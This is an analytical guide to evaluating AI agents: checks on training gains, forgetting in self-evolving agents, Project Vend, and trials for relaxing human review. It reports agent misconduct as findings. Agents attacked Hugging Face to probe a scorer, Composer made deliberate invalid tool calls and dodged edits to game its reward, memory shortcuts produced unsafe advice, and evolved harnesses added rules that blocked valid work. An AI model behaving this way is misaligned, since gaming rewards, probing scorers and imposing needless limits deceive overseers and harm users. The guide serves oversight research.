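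Agents can go well outside their task to investigate a scorer. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents that attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

### Three checks on a measured gain

The evaluator should score both the trained and untrained models on hidden tests, which neither has seen, built from the same specification as the visible ones. If the visible gain is 20 points and the hidden gain is 10, the visible tests exaggerate the improvement. The gap could come from cheating or poor work. Hidden tests that combine requirements are more useful than extra examples of the visible kind, because a narrow solution might pass those too. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added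 little to a model judge's ability to detect hacking in clear cases, so they are better for estimating the real gain than for explaining why it is smaller than the visible one.

The tests also have to stay hidden from the people choosing between versions. A team that trains 20 versions and keeps the one with the best hidden-test score is optimising for those tests, even if none of the versions was trained on them.

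Someone should read a random sample of passing runs from both models, preferably without knowing which model produced each one. If 17 of 100 passing runs are hacks, the estimated hack share is 17%, with a standard error of nearly 4 points. With a pass rate of 60%, the true success rate would be about 50%, with a standard error of a little over 2 points.

Software can search many more runs, but it misses some hacks. Zhong and colleagues used two Claude models to look for cheating. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on software repairs. They missed one cheat because the agent had justified it as keeping the program compatible with older versions. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but warns that its search tool may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, likewise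 treats the rates from its automated monitor as lower bounds.

If people have confirmed every flagged case, and the monitor's detection rate on known cheats is available, the evaluator can correct for the misses:

hack share = confirmed share / detection rate

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of hacks, and the cheating it finds is confirmed in 10% of passing runs. Hacks then account for about 17% of passing runs. With a pass rate of 60%, the true success rate is 50%, but using the uncorrected 10% would put it at 54%. The detection rate has to be measured on similar tasks, since a rate measured on short problems would be much too high for software repairs.

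An evaluator can check a gain against a second measure that was not used in training. For a coding agent, this could be how often maintainers accept its changes without rework, and for a writing agent, ratings from people who have not seen the automatic grades. Another copy of the model that supplied the reward is a weak choice because it may share the agent's mistakes, as the two copies of GPT-3.5 did when they edited essays. If the training score rises by 20 points and the second measure doesn't move, the evaluator should look for hacks before accepting the gain as real, although the second measure might also be too crude to detect a real gain.

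An evaluator who removes a constraint has to apply all three checks to runs both with and without it. Otherwise a rise in hacking can hide a loss of real performance, as it did when the harness stopped protecting the test files.

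## Testing agents that keep learning after release

Most of the agents discussed so far had stopped learning before they were tested. A self-evolving agent keeps changing after release by training on its own attempts, saving notes or rewriting parts of its harness. It can therefore lose a capability it gained in training even if no one loosens its runtime constraints, and it can learn a reward hack that its developers could not have found before release.

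### Four things an agent can change

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts these changes by the part of the agent they affect: the model's weights, the memory, the tools, or the workflow (the prompts, steps and checks that the harness runs through).

| What changes | How the agent can lose an old skill | How it can pick up a bad habit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training on new tasks shifts weights that old tasks depend on | Practice on harmless tasks weakens its refusals |
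| Memory | New notes push out old ones or outrank them in a search | It saves a lucky shortcut as a success |
| Tools | A full library drops the tools it has used least | It reuses a tool with a security flaw |
| Workflow | A rule written for new tasks blocks correct work on old ones | A step that prefers detailed answers picks a harmful one |

Only further training changes the model itself. If the weights stay frozen, the model keeps its trained capabilities, and restoring a saved copy of the old memory, tools and workflow should bring back the old performance.

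### Rerunning old tasks after every round

Testing an agent only on the tasks an update was meant to improve can't show whether it got worse at others. After each round of learning, the evaluator should test a disposable copy of the agent, as in the test of duration, on held-out tasks of every kind, including kinds it learned earlier and kinds it hasn't yet encountered.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to three methods, all using Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights. ReasoningBank saves lessons from past tasks and retrieves the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the agent's prompt. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory, the skill files and the code that controls the agent. The agents practised 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of the next, without being told when the kind changed.

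In the study, plasticity is the gain over the original agent right after practice. Forgetting is the fall in score from that point to the end of the run, and interference is any drop below the original score on tasks the agent hasn't practised yet. The retention ratio is the gain at the end of the run divided by the plasticity.

One pair of task types required opposite habits. In the first, the user's request left out information that the agent had to ask for. In the second, the request was complete, and needless questions counted against the agent. The original agent succeeded on 53.8% of tasks of the first type, and the table shows the gains on those tasks in percentage points.

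| Method | Gain after practising them | Gain after practising the second kind | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 12.5 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
| GEPA | 15.5 | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| Meta-Harness | 9.5 | 11.5 | 1.21 |

GEPA asked for missing information in 29.8% of runs after learning the first kind of task, but in only 11.2% after learning the second. ReasoningBank kept its old lessons but often retrieved the wrong ones. Requests for the two kinds of task look almost identical, and by the end 52% of the lessons it retrieved for the first kind came from the second.

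Meta-Harness kept its gain mostly by changing less. It accepts only edits that raise accuracy on a validation set, and it rejected at least half of those proposed. It ended up 2 points worse than the original agent on the second kind of task. A high retention ratio can therefore mean that an agent has nearly stopped learning, so evaluators should report the ratio alongside the gain on new tasks.

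A sudden collapse may also come from a software fault rather than forgetting. *SEAGym* (2026) describes an agent that solved only 1 of 20 current tasks after an update broke the message order that the harness requires. Repairing the fault raised the score to 10 of 20 and cut errors on replayed old tasks from 66 to 5. Evaluators should check for such faults first, as with any other runtime change.

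### How much agents forget

The largest losses come from coding agents that rewrote their own harness. Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, started with a simple harness around DeepSeek-V4-Flash that solved 82% of 50 software repair tasks. Meta-Harness raised this to 94%. After five more rounds of evolution on a different task, adding features to software, the agent solved only 32% of the repairs, 50 percentage points fewer than with the original harness.

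Moving from repairs to writing tests was even worse. The repair score fell to about 2% with Meta-Harness and to zero with another method, AHE. The harnesses had evolved on the same 50 repair tasks used to score them, so the original gain may be inflated, but that can't explain a fall to zero.

To find the cause, Zhao and colleagues took the best repair harness, which scored 96%, and added one group of later changes at a time. A check that rejected any submission altering files other than tests reduced the score to zero, because the check suits an agent that writes tests, not one that must change a program to repair it. A workflow for adding features lowered the score to 66% and more than tripled the running time, partly because it blocked network commands such as pip and git. New rules about time limits left the score at 96% but made runs 79% longer.

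The model could still repair code, but the harness rejected the repairs. One harness did learn to apply the tests-only rule selectively, recognising test-writing tasks by a fixed phrase in all their prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts, this selective behaviour did not develop. Labelling each rule with the kind of task it applies to might prevent much of the damage, if the agent can reliably recognise the task.

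Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, found smaller losses when they changed each of the four parts separately. They compared plain evolution with a protected version that tries to preserve what the agent needs for old tasks. The table shows success on old tasks after the agent learned new ones.

| What changed | Order of learning | Old tasks tested | Plain (%) | Protected (%) |
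|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple, then complex customer service | Simple service tasks | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Skill library (GPT-4o mini) | Algebra, geometry, number theory | Algebra | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| Weights (Qwen3-0.6B) | Anatomy, biochemistry, dentistry | Anatomy | 29.4 | 30.5 |
| Memory (average of two models) | Three areas of mathematics, then geometry | The first three areas | 81.6 | 83.3 |

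These columns show how much protection helped, but measuring forgetting requires a score from before the new learning. For memory, that score was 83.9%, so plain evolution lost 2.3 points and protected evolution lost 0.7. The paper's charts also show algebra and anatomy scores declining as the agents moved to later subjects. In the workflow experiment, the plain agent kept adding checks to handle complex tasks, and these checks then rejected valid but unusual actions on simple tasks.

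The evidence suggests that agents forget in all four ways, but how much they forget is uncertain. The workflow difference is 8 tasks out of 68 in a single round of evaluation. The memory loss of 2.3 points is only about one and a half times its standard error if the answers are independent. The skill and weight experiments used small or old models.

### Deciding what to protect

Yu and colleagues call their method capability-preserving evolution. Instead of choosing the update that does best on new tasks, it minimises

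loss on new tasks + λ × disruption to what old tasks need

A larger λ protects old skills more strongly but leaves less room for new ones.

The method depends on measuring disruption well, because a small change can do more harm than a large one. Suppose the agent is already at its best on the old tasks, and training on new tasks then moves it a small distance η along the slope g of the new-task loss. The loss on old tasks rises by about

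½ η² gᵀHg

where H describes how sharply the old-task loss rises in each direction. If it stays flat in the direction of the update, the agent can learn the new task almost for free.

For weights, the method approximates H with one importance value F for each weight. It estimates F from 100 training examples of the old subject, by measuring how much the model's probabilities for the answers change when that weight changes. Moving a weight by d adds a penalty of ½Fd². If two weights with importances of 10 and 0.1 both move by 0.1, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.0005, so training will mostly adjust the second weight.

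This argument doesn't carry over neatly to the other parts, because a written workflow or a note has no slope. There the method relies on practical rules:

- For a workflow, it extracts the main objectives, output requirements and known failures to avoid from the version that handled the old tasks, and gives them to the model that proposes revisions.
- The skill library holds 30 entries, and the plain agent deletes the least used ones when it is full. Geometry skills therefore disappear once geometry problems stop arriving. The protected agent merges similar skills to make room and avoids deleting those that were useful in the past.
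- In memory, a note becomes harder to delete or rewrite each time the agent uses it and judges the result correct. Notes with little such support remain easy to change.

A weakness of the memory rule is that the agent supplies the evidence itself. If a shortcut repeatedly appears to succeed, the rule will protect it. An outside check on success would make the method much safer, especially in work where mistakes are harder to spot than in mathematics.

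Protection did not always reduce new learning. In the workflow experiment with GPT-5.1, the protected agent also did better on the complex tasks, scoring 33.4% against the unprotected agent's 23.9%. Most of that difference came from retail, one of the three domains.

### What a model can't do and what it no longer does

An agent that fails an old task may still be able to do it. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a model *can* do when prompted well, what it *will* do by default, and *how* reliably it follows instructions and formats. They trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and measured the changes on 28 existing benchmarks.

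These are some of the relative changes after supervised fine-tuning on the legal data, averaged over the models in each family.

| Group | Measure | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | Knowledge, mathematics and coding | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Will | Attempting tasks with missing details | −17.5% | −54.9% |
| Will | Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| How | Keeping track over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% |

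A test of knowledge alone would have missed the largest changes. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, but a model that refuses twice as many incomplete requests will seem much less capable to its users. Abilities can also decline sharply, as when Llama's performance across languages fell by 29.4%. Qwen models changed less on most measures.

The average loss also depended on the training method. It was nearly 13% with supervised fine-tuning and under 3% with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Applying DPO after supervised fine-tuning turned a 14.1% fall in how fully Llama answered questions into a 4.8% gain. A model is unlikely to relearn a lost ability so easily from general preference data, so the fine-tuned Llama had probably stopped giving full answers by default.

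A change in an agent's habits can lower a score that is meant to measure its ability. For instance, a model that writes out less of its reasoning may get more problems wrong. To check for this, an evaluator can repeat the old tasks that the agent failed, with explicit instructions to work in the old way. If the agent then succeeds, its default way of working has changed, and a better prompt may be enough to fix it. If it still fails, the evaluator can restore the old harness and then the old weights to find which change caused the loss.

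### Losing safety without losing skill

An update can make an agent both better at its work and more dangerous, so evaluators need to rerun safety tests as well as old tasks. Shao and colleagues used a program called AFlow to search for a better coding workflow and kept the version that scored highest on coding problems. That version refused far fewer requests for harmful code, because it wrote three answers and chose the best, and it tended to choose a detailed, working attack over a harmless imitation.

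Memory had an even larger effect. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The researchers then put these strategies in its prompt and asked it for harmful code.

| Refusals of harmful requests (%) | Before | After | After, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Workflow | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |

The model's weights stayed the same in both cases, so this is a change in the agent's default behavior. Training a model on its own attempts can also make it less safe. Models that invented and solved their own coding tasks became less safe on every benchmark tested, even when their training data contained nothing harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers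 from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

An agent that learns from its remembered successes can start to pursue high ratings instead of serving its users. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved well for more than 50 rounds, so a test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and saved the experience. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had come to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

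Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 artificial histories in which a bad shortcut had earned good feedback. In one, a medical agent that had earned good feedback for reassuring patients told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading models of the time often followed such shortcuts, but gave no unsafe answers without these histories in memory. Telling the agents to treat memories as references and decide for themselves reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4%.

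*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test of 11 newer models on the same kind of cases. In customer service, ten of them gave unsafe answers in 90% to 100% of cases with the memory and in at most 10% without it. The eleventh, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in any field, so a capable agent can use memory without copying its shortcuts. The sales cases are weaker evidence because the other ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of them without memory. Each field had only ten cases.

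A reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but left it unsafe in every customer service case. Liu and colleagues conclude that such reminders offer only superficial protection, which fits the memory results but is too pessimistic about tools. Without a warning, agents adopted code with hidden malicious parts from online repositories in 82% to 95% of cases. A warning cut Gemini 3 Pro's rate from 95.0% to 2.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 86.2% to 3.1%, but made no difference to Seed-OSS-36B. Claude reused its own unsafe tools in 40% of cases with or without the warning.

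### When continued learning keeps its gains

Despite the forgetting, all three methods tested by Chen and colleagues improved the agent overall. By the end, its average score across all kinds of task had risen by 3.7 points with GEPA, 2.5 with ReasoningBank and 1.4 with Meta-Harness. The gains appeared in three of the four task sequences. In the fourth, where the agent moved between three databases, the average change was close to zero or slightly negative.

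Some gains grew over time. GEPA's gain on simulated science experiments rose from 4.7 points right after practising them to 7.5 points after another 100 tasks on unrelated subjects. It had added new sections to its prompt and kept the old ones word for word. In another sequence, it condensed seven sections of database advice into a single section less than a third as long, and a 4-point gain on one database disappeared.

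All these agents relied on feedback from an external program that checked whether each practice task had succeeded. Meta-Harness also depended on its validation gate. Without the gate, the combined loss from interference and forgetting rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points on the database tasks and from 0.5 to 5.5 on the pair with conflicting habits. The gate tested only the current kind of task, so it protected old skills mainly by rejecting edits. A gate that also tested old tasks could allow more edits and still block the harmful ones.

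Feedback on success is not enough to prevent losses, because the coding agents of Zhao and colleagues had it too. Their losses may have been so much larger because the evolved harness enforced its new rules in code. A model can sometimes ignore a bad instruction in a prompt, but it can't ignore a bad rule in code, because the software rejects any repair that breaks it.

Liu and colleagues also found a case in which an agent became safer by changing itself. They let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's revised instructions to four models and exposed them to 30 attacks hidden in web pages. The share of attacks that succeeded fell for every model. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 53% to 33%.

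These agents had no score to learn from, but they did have useful forum posts to read. Of the 100 most popular posts, 34 discussed safety, which the researchers attribute to human interference. The same agents might well have become less safe on a forum with worse advice.

### Learning from live users

Commercial products can learn from far more feedback than any of these experiments used. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs its test suites, including its own CursorBench, and releases the new version if it finds no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can train each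 version almost entirely on that version's own behaviour.

In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but they were measured on real work without simulated users. Cursor reported the figures itself, and they may overlap with the signals that Composer was trained to improve. Cursor doesn't publish its regression test results, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the older versions' skill remains.

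Composer also learned two shortcuts. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer could avoid a penalty by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Composer began doing this deliberately, and Cursor responded by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other shortcut was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of interactions with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

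A score based only on completed edits can hide this kind of loss. Suppose an agent edits code for 100 requests and gets 60 right. It then starts asking questions instead of editing on the 30 hardest requests, where it would have got 5 right. It now gets 55 of 70 edits right, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 79% even though it makes five fewer correct edits. In CapTrack's terms, the agent can still make the other 30 edits but no longer does so by default.

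Jackson and colleagues argue that hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when their work isn't done. This is plausible when an agent asks an unnecessary question or makes a broken edit, but less plausible when it introduces a security flaw that nobody discovers for months. Most users currently respond within an hour of an edit. The company expects future agents to work alone for several hours. It would then have fewer reactions to learn from, but each would be about a finished piece of work.

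## Monitoring a deployed agent and deciding which constraints to relax

Once people use an agent for real work, its developers can see how it handles tasks that nobody designed as a test. But the agent nearly always runs with constraints in place, so good results don't show which constraints it could do without. To find out, developers need to run a trial that compares work done with a constraint to work done without it.

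### An AI shopkeeper in two phases

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, a real-world counterpart to the simulated Vending-Bench. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, but nothing forced it to research a price before offering it. People restocked the fridge, and the agent's emails reached only Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler.

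The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers talked it into many discount codes. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but resumed them within days.

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's follow-up, *Project Vend* (2025), the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It also gained software for tracking customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, a web browser, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its prompts also included an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

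Anthropic counts the required checks among the most effective changes. This is plausible because many of the early losses came from prices that Claudius hadn't researched. But the model, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and customers were starting to tire of pressing for discounts. Running Sonnet 3.7 in the new harness would have shown how much of the improvement came from the harness.

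Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, a "CEO" agent running on the same model, but this added check did little good. Although discounts fell by about 80%, the CEO approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale. The two agents shared many blind spots. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly found that copies of a single model failed on the same tasks.

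Human checks stayed in place throughout. Claudius had no access to a payment interface in the second phase, so a person had to approve every purchase. Staff also stopped it from agreeing to a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, which US law forbids, and from hiring a security guard at less than the minimum wage. The better results therefore don't show that Claudius could run the shop alone. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that within a year the project grew into AI-run stores and cafes, where similar mistakes could cost more.

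### Twice the code, with less human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a much larger field study, comes closer to showing what happens when a constraint loosens. It followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The average developer produced 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise.

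He and colleagues estimate that the developers' own use of AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data aren't enough to determine how much of it was due to AI.

Human review thinned out over the same period, while automated review expanded.

| Share of pull requests with | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
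| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to review less, but the company didn't choose at random which changes skipped human review. If people mainly let safe changes skip it, the results are little evidence about riskier ones. Counting reversals also misses security flaws and code that is hard to maintain, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

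An overall rate can also hide a problem with unreviewed changes. Suppose developers later have to undo 2% of reviewed changes and 3% of unreviewed ones. If a third of changes skip review, the overall rate is 2.3%, close to the 2% for reviewed changes, even though the rate for unreviewed changes is 50% higher.

People still steer most of the work at Google DeepMind. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. According to a Chinese article, Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), AI completed 91.3% of DeepMind's internal code changes by September, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were "fully autonomous". The other 88% or so needed a human to set direction, correct the work or rewrite parts of it.

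A request counted as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instructions, so it could still have included some correction. The figure also leaves out code review. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that human developers across Google review the code that AI writes, so an "autonomous" change may still have had a reviewer.

### What success under review leaves out

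Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, 20 of them are faulty, and reviewers catch 15 of those. The company releases 85 changes, of which 5 are faulty, or about 6%. Without review it would release all 100, and 20% would be faulty. The company can't infer the 20% rate from the released work alone, because a more careful agent with less strict reviewers could also produce the 6%.

Records of what reviewers rejected would help, but they don't fully predict what happens without review. Faults that nobody catches stay in the code the agent reads, so its error rate could rise. People may also have given the agent only work they knew they could check. If reviewers reported most of the faults, the number of reported faults will fall when they stop reviewing, at least until customers start to complain.

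### How much freedom people give agents

Users tend to loosen constraints as they gain experience. The best data come from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users do this throughout about 20% of their sessions, and users with around 750 sessions do it in more than 40%. Part of the rise may come from people learning to change the settings.

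Experienced users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the study. They seem to be intervening occasionally instead of approving every step, which is a different constraint and not simply a weaker one. Long unattended runs are still rare. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, but the median stayed at about 45 seconds.

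Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". According to The Decoder, Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is weak support for leaving an agent alone, because few people would want unsupervised work that fails half the time. The five hours are also human working time, so they aren't comparable with the length of Claude's turns.

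Some constraints are already weaker than they look. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's requests, according to Resilient Cyber. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% could mean that most requests are harmless or that people approve them without reading. An evaluator can tell these apart by mixing plainly bad requests into a test environment and counting how many of them users approve.

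Many of the contributions that agents make to public software projects get no recorded human review. Amplifying, which tracks agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5% of merged agent pull requests in notable projects in July and August 2026, although the sample included only 268 pull requests. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.

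*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, with a typical gap of 8.1 percentage points. AI isn't necessarily the reason, because the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Contributors the paper calls fleet operators had a review rate below 30%. In early 2024, before any AI-written pull requests were detectable in the data, their rate was already only about 50%, compared with about 80% for other work.

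Companies may have become more cautious in 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys by the news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose companies deploy agents, the share whose companies allowed agents to change live systems without human review, or were working towards allowing it within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. In August, 32% already allowed it, but only for particular low-risk agents or changes.

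The size of the fall is doubtful. The August survey had 140 respondents, and each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members. Plumb notes that support also fell among people with the final say on AI purchases, from 88% to 61%, and concludes that the different mix of respondents can't explain the whole shift. But the two groups probably differed in other ways too, because the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and real use is unlikely to have grown that fast.

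In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose companies test AI features internally said that at least one agent or other feature that passed had caused a failure customers noticed in the past year. This is a share of respondents rather than of features, so a company with hundreds of AI features counts even if only one failed. It is still a good reason to keep measuring after release.

### Knowing what changed

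Before relaxing any constraints, the people responsible for an agent need to be able to tell when its performance changes and why. They should record which model and harness version handled each task, including the prompt, tools, permissions and limits. If a supplier updates the model in the same week that someone removes an approval step, and the success rate then falls, they can at least see from these records that there are two possible causes.

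They also need a fixed set of probe tasks, which a disposable copy of the agent attempts at regular intervals. Panellists in InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) recommended this kind of continuous evaluation because agents can fail silently. The probes should stay the same because live work changes. Users may bring harder requests as they come to trust the agent, and its success rate will then fall even if its ability hasn't declined.

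| Success on live work | Success on probes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | The work has changed |
| Falls | Falls | The agent or its harness has changed |
| Steady | Falls | The agent has lost a skill that current work rarely needs |

Running the untrained model on the same probes shows whether the trained gain persists. Live work can't provide this comparison unless the company gives customers the worse model. The probes should include hidden tests. The company should also add a separate set of recent tasks from time to time, because old probes may stop resembling the agent's live work.

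### Relaxing one constraint for part of the work

The safest first step is a dry run, in which the constraint stays on but the software records what would have happened without it. For human review, this means saving each piece of work before the reviewer sees it and noting what the reviewer changed. A dry run takes little effort, and if reviewers catch a serious fault every week, that may be enough reason to keep the review. It can't show how the agent or its users would behave if they knew that nobody was checking.

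The next step is to switch the constraint off for a random share of low-risk work, perhaps 10%. The software should choose the tasks before anyone looks at them. If employees choose, they will probably pick easy ones, and the unreviewed work will look better than it should.

Someone then has to judge work from both groups in the same way, without knowing which group it came from. If reviewers find the faults in one group and customers find them in the other, the group without review will seem to have fewer faults only because customers notice less. When the constraint is review itself, this means auditing a sample of finished work from both groups after release.

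Tasks can also affect each other. An unreviewed fault in a shared program may cause trouble for the next task, even if that task is in the reviewed group. Assigning whole projects or customers to one group avoids this but requires more tasks, by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per customer and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for the same customer. With 20 tasks per customer and a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs nearly twice as many.

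Operators should relax only one constraint at a time. But two constraints can prevent the same failure, so if each seemed unnecessary when relaxed alone, they need another trial with both relaxed. Removing all constraints at once is better left to the probes, where a failure harms nobody.

Before the trial begins, the team should write down the rule for restoring the constraint, because nobody has a result to defend yet. For example, the team might restore human review if success falls by more than 5 points, or immediately if the agent exposes a customer's data. The rule should name someone who can act on it, and that person should test the switch that restores the constraint.

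### How many tasks a trial needs

Small trials miss substantial losses. The usual standard is 5% significance and 80% power. This means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. If success is p₁ with the constraint and p₂ without it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

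tasks. For a fall from 60% to 55%, this is 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0025, or about 1,530 per group. A fall to 50% takes only about 385, because doubling the size of the fall cuts the number of tasks to a quarter.

These numbers assume groups of equal size. If only 10% of the tasks run without the constraint, detecting the 5-point fall takes about 860 tasks without the constraint and 7,750 with it. This puts fewer tasks at risk, but at 200 tasks a day, the trial lasts about six weeks instead of two.

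Measuring the change in the trained gain takes even more tasks, because it requires scoring both the trained and untrained models with and without the constraint. If the untrained model succeeds on 40% of tasks in both conditions, each of the four groups needs about 3,040 tasks to detect a 5-point drop in the gain.

Running each task both with and without the constraint can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Tasks vary in difficulty, which adds noise when the two conditions use separate groups of tasks. When tasks are paired this way, only those whose outcomes differ matter. Suppose 10% of tasks succeed only with the constraint, 5% succeed only without it, and the other 85% turn out the same either way. Success rates still differ by 5 points, but about 470 pairs are enough, or 940 runs instead of 3,060. Pairing would save nothing if a task's two outcomes were unrelated.

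Pairing suits probes and work that the agent can do in a copy, such as writing two versions of a code change when only one will go live. It doesn't suit actions that can happen only once, such as deciding a customer's refund request, because the agent can't grant the refund under one set of rules and refuse it under another.

Checking the results too often causes false alarms, because each test can find a difference by chance. If a team tests at the 5% level after each of 20 equal batches and stops as soon as it finds a difference, it has about a 25% chance of finding one that isn't there. Weekly probes, if tested independently at the 5% level, will also produce two or three false alarms a year on average.

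A simple remedy is to plan the number of looks at the data in advance and use a stricter significance threshold for each one. Five looks at the 1% level keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%. If a weekly probe gives a bad result, the first response can be to run it again. But after a severe incident, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, nobody should wait for statistical significance before responding.

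The opposite mistake is to treat a result that isn't significant as proof that nothing was lost. With 385 tasks per group, a real fall in the success rate from 60% to 55% would go undetected about 70% of the time. The team should decide how large a loss it can accept and relax the constraint only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss.

If an agent completes n independent tasks without a disaster, the true disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean tasks, the rate could still be about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks, and few trials can run that many. For the worst outcomes, then, a clean record alone can't justify relaxing a constraint.

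### What to relax last

Two questions help to put constraints in order. Can someone undo the damage if the agent gets it wrong? And would anyone still notice?

| Constraint | Can someone undo the damage? | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on steps | Mostly, apart from wasted time and money | Yes, from the bill |
| Approval for edits in a separate copy | Yes, by discarding the copy | Yes, if tests and review still follow |
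| Human review before release | Often, but not after a data leak | Only in part |
| Approval for payments, deletions and outside emails | Often not | Usually, but too late |
| Protected tests, logs and audits | Depends on what they fail to catch | Often not |

The cap on steps is a good constraint to relax first, as long as a spending limit remains. Restrictions on edits in a separate copy can be relaxed next. Project Vend followed a similar order when Anthropic gave Claudius a web browser but no way to pay. Web searches are safer to allow first because a bad one wastes only a little time, while a bad purchase may be irreversible.

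Human review of finished work is harder to classify because it both prevents failures and reveals them. A team that relaxes it should keep auditing a random sample large enough to detect a change in the fault rate. An audit of 50 changes a month will find two or three faults on average if 5% are faulty and five if 10% are, a difference that chance could easily produce. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review and tracking which code people no longer read.

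Human review may also be hard to bring back. At the company studied, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. If the company wanted to restore full human review, it might not have enough reviewers, and those it had would be less familiar with the code. A team that wants to be able to restore review has to keep its reviewers in practice.

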